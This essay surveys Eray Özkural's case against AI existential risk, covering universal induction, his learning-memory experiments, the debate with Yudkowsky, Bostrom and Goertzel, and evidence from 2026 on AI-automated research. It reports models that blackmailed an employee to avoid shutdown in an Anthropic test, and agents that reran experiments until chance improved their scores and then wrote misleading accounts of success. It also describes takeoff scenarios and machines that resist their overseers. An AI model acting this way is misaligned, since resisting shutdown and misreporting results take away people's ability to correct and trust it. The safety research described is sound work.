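# Examachine: Eray Özkural's Blog and His Case Against AI Existential Risk

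## Eray Özkural, his research and the views he opposed

Examachine is the blog of Eray Özkural, a Turkish computer scientist nicknamed Exa. He works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and solve problems across about the same range as humans. In the 2010s Özkural attacked the claim that a badly programmed AI could pose an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The best-known advocates of that claim were Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Özkural calls their view "AI eschatology", after the branch of theology about the end of the world.

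Özkural made his fullest case in a paper, *Godseed* (2014), rather than on his blog. The paper first appeared in February, a few months before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Özkural revised it in October 2016. The revised text cites work from 2015, including a paper by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, so some of its arguments may date from after 2014. This account of his views relies on the revised text and his other papers, not on blog posts. *Godseed* opens with an attack on the premises of AI eschatology. It then goes through eleven top-level goals, which Özkural calls meta-rules, that someone might give to a superhuman machine, from preserving life and culture to maximising capital.

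Özkural expected human-level machines fairly soon, but he denied that they were likely to kill everyone. The bibliography page *Eray Özkural* lists at least 23 papers between 2004 and 2021, a 2013 doctoral thesis on parallel data mining, and papers at most of the annual AGI conferences from 2011 onward. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2011) used Nvidia's projections for its graphics processors to calculate that computers would match the energy efficiency of the human brain by 2023, or by 2026 on a slower estimate. He thought technological progress might speed up very rapidly after that.

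### Universal induction

Most of Özkural's research builds on the work of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of AI. The two corresponded occasionally until October 2009, and a question Solomonoff raised at a seminar in Istanbul in 2006 led to Özkural's main project. Solomonoff's central idea was universal induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

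It works like this. Write the data as a string of bits, $x$. A hypothesis is any program that, on some fixed computer, prints a string beginning with $x$. Now give each program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. That is the chance of writing the program by accident if you toss a fair coin for every bit, so each additional bit halves the weight. (No program may be the beginning of another one, a condition that keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The sum of the weights is the algorithmic probability of the data:

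$P(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$, over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$.

Predicting the next bit requires computing this sum twice, once for the data followed by 0 and once for the data followed by 1. The probability that a 1 comes next is $P(x1) / (P(x0) + P(x1))$, so each program counts toward the bit it outputs next in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. On some machine, a 10-bit program prints "01" over and over, and a 15-bit program prints "01" five times and then only 1s. Both reproduce the ten observed bits, so the data alone give no reason to choose between them. For the eleventh bit, the short program prints 0 and the long one prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the method would give 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, and 1 a probability of about 3%. If the eleventh bit then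 turned out to be 1, the method would discard the short program and give the long one all the weight.

Adding a 12-bit program that also prints 0 next raises the probability of 0 to 40/41. The method never selects one best theory while several still fit the data. Özkural contrasts this with minimum message length, a related method from 1968 that selects the theory giving the shortest combined description of theory and data.

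Solomonoff proved that if some computable probability distribution generates the data, the procedure's total expected squared error over the whole sequence stays below a constant of roughly $(k \ln 2)/2$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the distribution. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 35, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion. A 2026 paper, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, still uses the same universal mixture of programs.

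No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so anyone using the method has to approximate it. The standard approximation is Levin search, which gives every candidate program running time in proportion to its weight and doubles the time limit until one fits. Its running time grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so finding a 400-bit solution takes on the order of $2^{400}$ times as long as running it. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) compared this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than $10^{120}$ operations. With that many operations, a blind search is not guaranteed to find a regularity more complex than about 400 bits. A learner that starts from nothing each time is therefore unworkable in practice.

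Universal induction only makes predictions. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, adds actions and rewards. The agent uses universal induction to predict the outcome of each available course of action, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Much writing about AI risk imagines an advanced AI roughly like this, as something that maximises a quantity by acting on the world, but Özkural regarded AIXI as one design among several. In 2011 he listed what he took to be the axioms of AI: a universal computer, the ability to learn any program that it can express, probabilistic prediction, a preference for simple explanations, and the use of past experience to speed up later predictions. He deliberately left out autonomy, along with a robotic body and human-like behaviour, because he did not consider any of them essential to intelligence.

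### A memory for solved problems

The last of those axioms came out of an experiment. Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, described Heuristic Algorithmic Memory, a system that stores past solutions and uses them to guide later searches. The system searches for programs in Scheme, a small general-purpose programming language. It builds them from a grammar in which every rule has a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. Levin search tries the more probable programs first.

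Each time the system solves a problem, it rewrites the grammar. It makes the rules that appeared in the solution more probable and adds the solution as a function that later programs can call. It also removes the solution's details one layer at a time, leaving templates that other programs can fill in. Finally, it searches its stored solutions for fragments that occur at least twice and adds those as building blocks. These changes shorten the implicit code for anything that resembles an earlier answer. Each bit of information that an old solution shares with a new one can halve the new search, not counting the overhead of using the memory.

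Özkural tested the system on 144 processor cores with six small functions, each of which it had to learn from two to four examples: squaring a number, adding two numbers, testing for zero, raising to the fourth power, and the logical operations "nand" and "exclusive or". Learning all six took 7,150 seconds, or about two hours, with the memory switched off and 245 seconds with it on. For the fourth power, the system re-used its earlier solution for squaring, finding a program that squares a number and then squares the result. It found this program 272 times faster than it did without the memory. The time for "exclusive or" fell from 1,849 seconds to about 4. The memory grew by only 1,293 bytes. It helped much less on an easier set of three problems about inverting functions, where the total time fell from 17 seconds to 10.

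This is decent evidence that the memory carries something over from one problem to the next, but weak evidence about anything larger. A programmer could write each of these functions in a line or two, and squaring came before the fourth power in the training sequence. Özkural nevertheless scaled the result up to his estimate of a human brain's processing speed and concluded that his system would then learn the whole sequence in 1.25 seconds, arguably better than most human students. But faster hardware only reduces the running time by a constant factor, while each additional bit of a solution that the memory cannot supply doubles it.

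Someone who builds such systems would understandably not think of an intelligent machine as having plans. A user supplies some examples, and the system tries out programs until one reproduces them, stores what it found, and stops. It tests candidate programs only on whether their output matches the examples, and does not score the state of the world outside the computer. Staying on is not part of what the system computes, so nothing in that computation would lead it to prevent anyone from switching it off.

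Özkural thought this pattern could solve very ambitious problems. In Solomonoff's general version, operator induction, the machine learns a probabilistic rule from pairs of questions and answers and applies it to new questions. Özkural considered this as hard as human-level AI. He imagined training such a machine on every solved problem in mathematics and physics, then asking it for a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity. He later used the example of a passive question-answerer like this to argue against the claim that advanced AI is dangerous.

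Özkural later went beyond passive machines. *Omega* (Özkural, 2018) describes a much larger architecture with eight representation languages, six classes of neural networks and a new version of the memory. After each task, Omega tries to improve its own problem-solving methods. It can also run agents that follow goals or maximise utility, though these are optional, in line with the 2011 axioms. Omega was still mostly a plan in 2018, when Özkural reported that two of the eight languages were working and left the experiments for later.

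In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2014) asked whether a digital copy of a human brain would have experiences, and thought it probably would. Because he holds that mental states are physical states, he also thought that changing the material must change the experience somewhat, even if its logical structure survives. He compared the copying to transferring a 35mm film to a digital format. In *Godseed* he demands legal personhood for robots that run on such simulations, and writes that he would not let anyone fit his own with a kill switch. He would therefore regard some of the machines that safety writers want to be able to shut down as people.

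### The views he opposed

The worry that AI could cause human extinction is older than the people Özkural argued with. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The comparison with religion was not new either, as the astronomer Martin Rees had likened belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture.

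Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which at first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. His default scenario was a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence through self-improvement. He thought the first machine to go through it could have almost unlimited physical power, so everything would depend on how it used that power. He wanted what he called friendly AI, a superintelligent system built so that its effects are good for humans. He also argued that human values are complex, and that a future shaped by a machine without them would be worthless from a human point of view.

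That left the problem of whose values to build in, given how much people disagree. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those improved wishes agreed. As Burden and colleagues point out, he meant this more as a philosophy of design than a blueprint, and he left open how much agreement would be enough.

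The institute later turned from building AI to studying its dangers. On 30 January 2013, it announced that it had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names.

Özkural singles out an argument in Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" as the source of the trouble. AI drives are aims, such as survival and gathering resources, that would serve almost any goal. A machine cannot achieve its goal if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to protect itself whatever the goal is. It has similar reasons to acquire resources, improve itself, behave rationally and stop people from changing its goal. Nobody needs to program these drives in, and they don't require malice or animal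 instinct. Omohundro's argument does require a machine that pursues goals, and a system like Heuristic Algorithmic Memory doesn't pursue any.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which Özkural credits to Omohundro, and Burden and colleagues credit to Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and that its overseers would try to stop it if they could, so it acts first to prevent them. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Every recount makes success a little more probable, so it now has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. The example is deliberately silly,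 and is meant to show how an instruction can produce a disaster when a powerful system carries it out to the letter.

Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a far wider audience and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. To Omohundro's drives he added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence, meaning roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, can be combined with any goal. The thesis implies that intelligence alone will not give machines good goals, though it does not imply that their goals will be bad. Their designers therefore have to get the goals right, and the paperclip example suggests how hard that would be. If a machine with the wrong goals became much more capable than people, it would have reasons to resist correction and probably the means to succeed. Özkural disputes almost every step of this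 argument, and he thinks the number of steps is itself a reason to disbelieve the conclusion.

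## The argument that catastrophe needs a long chain of unlikely events

Özkural's central charge is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask readers to grant one weak assumption after another, each only slightly fantastical, and then treat the end of the chain as a likely event. He argues that such a chain normally has a very low probability, and that below some level we should treat the conclusion like Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot in space that we needn't take seriously even though nobody can disprove it. He mentions 20% as the sort of extinction risk his opponents have in mind, and finds no evidence for a risk that high.

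He attacks seven tacit assumptions of his own choosing before he turns to the argument's formal premises. Most of them concern the danger, such as the assumption that an AI must be an agent. But two concern the proposed remedy: that human preferences can be made coherent, and that the United Nations could control a friendly AI that stops anyone from building a dangerous one. Those two don't belong in the chain, because if human preferences can't be made coherent, the remedy fails and disaster becomes more likely.

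### Goertzel's four premises

Özkural takes the formal premises from Ben Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research in name while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. In 2010 a number of commenters told Goertzel that building AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he had never seen a clear logical argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

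1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that doesn't respect humans' right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

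Özkural writes that Goertzel "ratifies" these conditions, which is misleading. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accept its premises, but he found only the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" and doubted the rest. He also stressed that he was not quoting anyone. Özkural is therefore attacking a critic's summary of the view, and in 2010 Goertzel listed Bostrom among the people who rejected that view.

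Özkural calls the claim about random minds the doctrine that "intelligence is the original sin". He points out that nobody has built a human-level mind and that the only minds we know belong to animals built much like us, so we have no idea what other minds are like. This is a fair objection to confidence in the claim, but it applies equally to confidence that most minds would be friendly.

Goertzel (2015) makes a better objection in *Superintelligence*, a review article named after Bostrom's book. He argues that people will design, teach and use the machine rather than pick a mind at random, and that its successors will develop from that starting point. Even if nearly all possible minds are indifferent to humans, the ones engineers build might not be. Goertzel applies the same point to the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible in principle. He notes that thermodynamics also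 allows, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, so being possible in principle doesn't make an outcome likely.

Özkural responds to the fragility of value argument by asking how we could depend on human values at all if they were fragile. He adds that more intelligence should help a machine learn ethics. He takes fragility to be a weakness in the values people hold, but Yudkowsky was more worried about copying those values. If a description of human values leaves out something important, a powerful machine that follows it could do terrible things from the first day, without any drift in its values. This is easy to miss because Goertzel describes the machine's values as diverging over time.

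Özkural directs most of his scorn at the hard takeoff and has no separate objection to the claim that an undesigned takeoff would be deadly. He comes closest when he remarks that designers can program intelligent goals and add as many constraints as they like, but this doesn't address his opponents' doubt that anyone knows which goals and constraints would work.

### Multiplying the premises

Suppose for now that the four premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all four are true is then the product of their probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.0001. If each has a probability of 0.7, it is about 0.24. If the premises are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.67 to reach the 20% that Özkural finds absurd.

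The chain has four links in every case, but the result varies by a factor of 2,400 depending on the inputs. Özkural is right that people tend to overrate conjunctions. Someone who finds each of four claims 70% likely may feel about 70% sure of the conclusion, when the right figure is 24%. But 24% is still an enormous risk of extinction. The length of a chain also depends partly on who describes it, since you can split almost any event into as many steps as you like.

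The premises are not independent, though. The correct formula for four claims is

$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) \times P(D \mid A, B, C)$,

where $P(B \mid A)$ means the probability of $B$ if $A$ is true. Each new premise gets the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true, which can be much higher than its probability on its own.

This matters for Goertzel's list because the claim about deadly takeoffs is already conditional. It describes what happens if a takeoff occurs. The claims about random minds and fragile values are mainly reasons to believe it, not further conditions that must also hold. If you give a hard takeoff a probability of 0.5, and a 0.4 chance of being deadly if it happens, the risk is 0.2. The 0.4 already includes your doubts about random minds and fragile values, so multiplying by another 0.7 for each counts those doubts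 twice and lowers the risk to 0.098, about half what it should be.

A shared cause can have a much larger effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that powerful planning is simple to build, and that in this case each of the four premises has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise each has a probability of about 0.011. Averaged over both cases, each premise has a probability of 0.1. If the premises were independent, the probability that all four hold would be one in ten thousand. But because they tend to be true together, it is about 0.066, more than 600 times higher.

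The shared cause in this example has some support in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant argues that programs able to plan their way to almost any outcome are probably simple, and asks why the path to the first one should be long. If that's right, a takeoff could come quickly, and the machine might draw little on human culture. Dependence between the events can also lower the risk. If a machine can become very capable only by absorbing human culture, the machines most able to take off may also be the ones that understand us best.

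Another reply to Özkural is that a disaster could happen in more than one way. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. His opponents considered more than one route. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, expected AGI to follow "a slow or hard takeoff", so refuting a hard takeoff would not have defeated the institute's case. Goertzel was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGI for massive destruction, and Özkural also thinks people should worry about those who would use robots for evil.

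This reply has the same weakness as Özkural's argument because it also depends on independence and reasonable probability estimates. If the three routes share most of their causes, their combined probability could be barely above 5%. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, their combined probability is only about three in ten thousand.

Özkural and Yudkowsky disagree more fundamentally about which outcome needs the chain. Özkural assumes that things go well unless several unlikely events all happen. Yudkowsky thinks that once a machine is far more capable than people, things go badly unless several difficult tasks all succeed: someone has to describe good goals, build them in, and keep them in place while the machine rewrites itself. If each task has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of a good outcome is about 34%. Multiplying probabilities doesn't show which description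 is right. Goertzel complains that Bostrom's book never carefully separates "possible" from "quite likely" and moves from one to the other without much justification.

Özkural's own low numbers have no better support. He writes that we may assign "very low arbitrary probabilities" to the premises, but he offers no data, survey or model for any of them. His best argument is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a good reason not to believe in a 20% risk because of a story alone, but ignorance about a new kind of machine doesn't justify a figure near zero either. The teapot is also a poor comparison, because nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit, while the leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, as Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Even a one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts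 to 800,000 expected deaths, so even a risk that small seems worth considering.

### The hard takeoff

Özkural calls the hard takeoff the "Achilles' heel" of AI eschatology and judges it less likely than the theory that extraterrestrials secretly govern the world. He describes it as an extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. He projects that this trend would lead to a singularity by 2035 if nothing impeded it. But he expects physical bottlenecks to slow progress greatly after 2030, because experiments and manufacturing take time however clever the designer is. The whole world would then reach a higher plateau of technology together.

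His description fits an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, which Goertzel quotes at length. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and asked what happens when AIs do the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = 48$ months,

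so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky's date for this was 2021, and he has since repudiated parts of the essay.

Suppose each doubling also needs six months of factory work and experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, which is the kind of bottleneck Özkural has in mind. Ten doublings then take about nine years, and each later one takes slightly more than six months. The fixed delay rules out infinite speed, and therefore the singularity, as he says it should. But computers are still a thousand times faster after nine years, and they keep getting about four times faster every year. Their speed would plateau only if the delays grew, for example because each improvement required a bigger experiment than the last.

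By the time of *Godseed* the debate had also moved beyond Moore's law. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson argued at length over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Some of those improvements would be better software for existing computers, which doesn't require a new chip factory, though testing it may take a lot of computing time.

Özkural's projection makes his confidence hard to understand. If the trend leads to a singularity by 2035 without bottlenecks, his confidence depends on how sure he is that the bottlenecks will be severe. Even a 10% doubt about that would leave a 10% chance of a singularity by his own reckoning, far more than anyone should give to secret alien rule. Goertzel, whom he cites as an ally, sides with Bostrom on this point. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, expected 16 years between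 human-level AI and the singularity, and Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly shorter.

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has since helped describe a route to superintelligence that involves no self-improvement. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, he and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind led a study which concluded that superintelligence could emerge even if each model stayed at human level, as long as computing power kept growing. A thousand copies that multiplied tenfold every year would become 100 million in five years. The study also names six obstacles. This route needs a vast amount of hardware, so it is the one most exposed to the bottlenecks Özkural predicts.

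### AI research by AI in 2026

Part of this could be checked by 2026, because AI companies had begun using their models to build the next ones. The results so far are mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

Owen and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI that month, described a direct test in which they gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a technique people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved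 only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not fully match the human method.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed all the engineering without help but struggled with the open-ended part of the research.

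These findings support Özkural's view that no runaway is under way, but not his reason for it. He expected factories and physical experiments to limit progress. The agents in Epoch AI's test had thousands of hours of computing but fell short because they lacked good ideas and didn't carry out known ones well. A better model could remove those limits, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling roughly every five months.

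The strongest evidence against him comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

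Depending on the analysis, the pace had risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and by 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubled pace means two years of progress in one, while Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. METR's result suggests that an accelerating feedback loop is real, but it doesn't show that the loop leads to anything that sudden.

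Google DeepMind's statements seem to conflict. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Much of the conflict may come from different definitions of the term. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that the term often means full automation with no human intervention, and by that definition nobody has reported it. The institute thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up. None of this tests Özkural's prediction about the years after 2030, or his date of 2035.

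Özkural's claim about who could bring about a singularity has held up less well. He called it pseudo-science to think that a single nation or "megacorporation" could do it, and thought that funding such rapid progress would take at least a very large nation. No company has produced a singularity, so the claim hasn't been refuted. But when METR set out to examine the most capable internal models for a risk study, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), it went to four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Özkural could fairly reply that these companies depend on other countries, since their most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the machines that print them from the Netherlands. That dependence doesn't give those countries a say in how the companies use the chips, however, and a takeoff, if one began, could begin inside one of the four.

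## Whether an intelligent machine needs goals, and which goals would be safe

A sudden jump to superhuman AI would be much less worrying if the resulting machine only answered questions. Özkural thinks advanced AI can work this way. He says his opponents mistake AIXI for the only possible design, and so assume that an AI must be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. He points out that most AI programs, including those that recognise speech or faces, are not agents. He considers it a fallacy to expect an intelligent machine to be a kind of person, and thinks it would be silly to build a robot that you had to talk into doing its job.

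### Machines that only answer questions

Özkural's example is a program that learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Given descriptions of mushrooms labeled edible or poisonous, it finds a rule and applies it to new mushrooms. It has no aim beyond giving the correct answer. Özkural ridicules the idea that a politician could ask such a machine how to win an election and get instructions that would end humanity.

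In the mushroom example, the machine's answer can't change the facts. Suppose you ask instead whether a bank will fail this year. The chance of failure is 30% if the machine prints "no", but 95% if it prints "yes", because depositors panic. A program that picks the answer most likely to come true will print "yes" and help to destroy the bank. A program that fits a rule to the records of past banks, and ignores its own influence, will print "no". Özkural's designs learn from past questions and answers, so they would probably print "no", at least until the records include banks that failed after the machine's earlier answers. He is right that a machine can be intelligent and fairly harmless, but even if it only gives answers, its harmlessness also depends on how it chooses them.

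Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case to the Singularity Institute. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows you the best one, but has no reason to trick you into taking it. He described a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky also noted that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so it assumes the point in dispute.

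Karnofsky's tool searches for plans, which is more than classifying mushrooms. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that such a tool would contain most of an agent's difficult parts. It would have to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of many actions, find a good plan and explain it. The explanation may be the hardest part. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rested on a tree of billions of possible moves. If a machine prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction.

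You could try to fix this by scoring the machine on how accurately people understand its predictions. Yudkowsky answers with a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This example needs a machine that predicts how the reader will react and counts that reaction toward its score, which Google Maps doesn't do. So the example doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents. Yudkowsky left open whether a planning tool might be the best option, and mainly wanted specialists to decide. But the example makes the politician's question look less silly. The most effective plan for winning an election might well include fraud, and a program could print that plan without any ill will,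 though someone would still have to carry it out.

### Why people turned tools into agents

Whether AI has to be an agent matters less if people will build agents anyway. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that they would, partly because human approval is slow. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. People also get worse at checking the machine as it improves. In a form of chess where humans chose among moves suggested by computers, the humans clearly helped at first. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

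Gwern also thought agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to think about a problem, often learns more from the same effort. An agent can also restrict itself to answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument doesn't establish how large the advantage is, and for some tasks there may be none. The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that if you ask a tool for the best plan that uses all your resources, the plan may be to put the tool itself to work directly, since it is one of those resources.

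Gwern's forecast has held up well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that search the scientific literature, propose a way to train another AI, run the training and try to improve on the result. Companies build agents partly for commercial reasons. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that users want them. Karnofsky had answered this point in 2012 by arguing that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent would ignore safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop such people. That may be true of a lone programmer racing for power, but the agents of 2026 come from large companies that also employ safety researchers.

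Language models also make prediction harder to separate from action. They first learn to predict text, which is close to what universal induction does. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate an agent after learning only to predict text. A few lines of code can connect such a model to an email account and send whatever it writes. Its predictions of what an agent would write then become actions, and Özkural's passive machine becomes an active one.

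### Designing out harmful drives

Özkural says he agrees with Omohundro that someone could give an agent harmful motivations, but he denies that every agent would have them. He thinks trouble comes from giving a fully autonomous machine goals that are selfish or have no end point. Designers can instead choose goals that benefit others and come to an end, add constraints, or not make the machine fully autonomous.

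Özkural pictures a designer who writes motivations into the machine, whereas engineers in 2026 mostly train a model on examples and find out afterwards how it behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that nobody at Anthropic intended. In one fictional test, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests, and that it had to act because being decommissioned would end its ability to do so.

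That is Omohundro's argument for self-preservation, and the stated goal wasn't selfish. Özkural could fairly reply that the goal was open-ended, and that he had warned against giving such goals to autonomous machines. But "serve American interests" is hardly more open-ended than many ordinary job descriptions. Anthropic also built the fictional test scenario to tempt the model, so we can't infer from the result how often this would happen in normal use.

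Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools such as email. In the unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the text it had learned from. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the tales of murderous machines that Özkural dismisses as bad science fiction helped shape how a real machine behaved.

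Research on repairing such failures is more favourable to Özkural. Chen and colleagues had their automated researchers tackle ten known problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods reduced all ten and still worked on tests that the agents had not trained against. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So engineers or their machines can remove a good deal of harmful behaviour once they know what to look for. But all ten problems had public tests, and Özkural's claim also has to cover problems nobody has thought to test for.

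### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Özkural also hopes that intelligence itself will help. He argues that a more intelligent agent understands the world better, including ethics, and so can form better goals. He points out that a robot needs intelligence to react correctly in an accident and save someone's life.

Özkural is surely right that a machine could learn from examples to predict which actions people will call wrong, just as it could learn which mushrooms are poisonous. But it could predict moral judgements without being motivated by them. A con artist, for example, uses a good sense of what honest people expect to cheat them. Özkural's argument works only if learning ethics would change what the machine aims at, and he gives no mechanism for that.

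In the blackmail test, the model that threatened Kyle had noted that its plan was an ethical grey area and "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because the stakes were high. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour than the smaller, less capable Claude Sonnet 4. That is only one comparison, but it counts against Özkural's view.

Anthropic's next experiments give him more support. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

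They got the same result with about 28 times less text, using very different examples in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model became far less likely to blackmail anyone, even though nobody in the examples was threatening to shut the AI down. After this training, a model in Kyle's company considered using the affair, rejected the idea as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown. So teaching a model to reason well about other people's problems can change its own conduct, which is close to what Özkural hoped for.

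The quality of the advice mattered a lot, though. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely below where it started. People had decided what the model should value and trained it to match, so the result is much stronger evidence for careful teaching than for the idea that a machine would arrive at good values by becoming more intelligent.

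The models also did not apply some of the knowledge to themselves. They gave different answers when asked "what do you think?" and when asked what Claude believes, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model trained directly on situations resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

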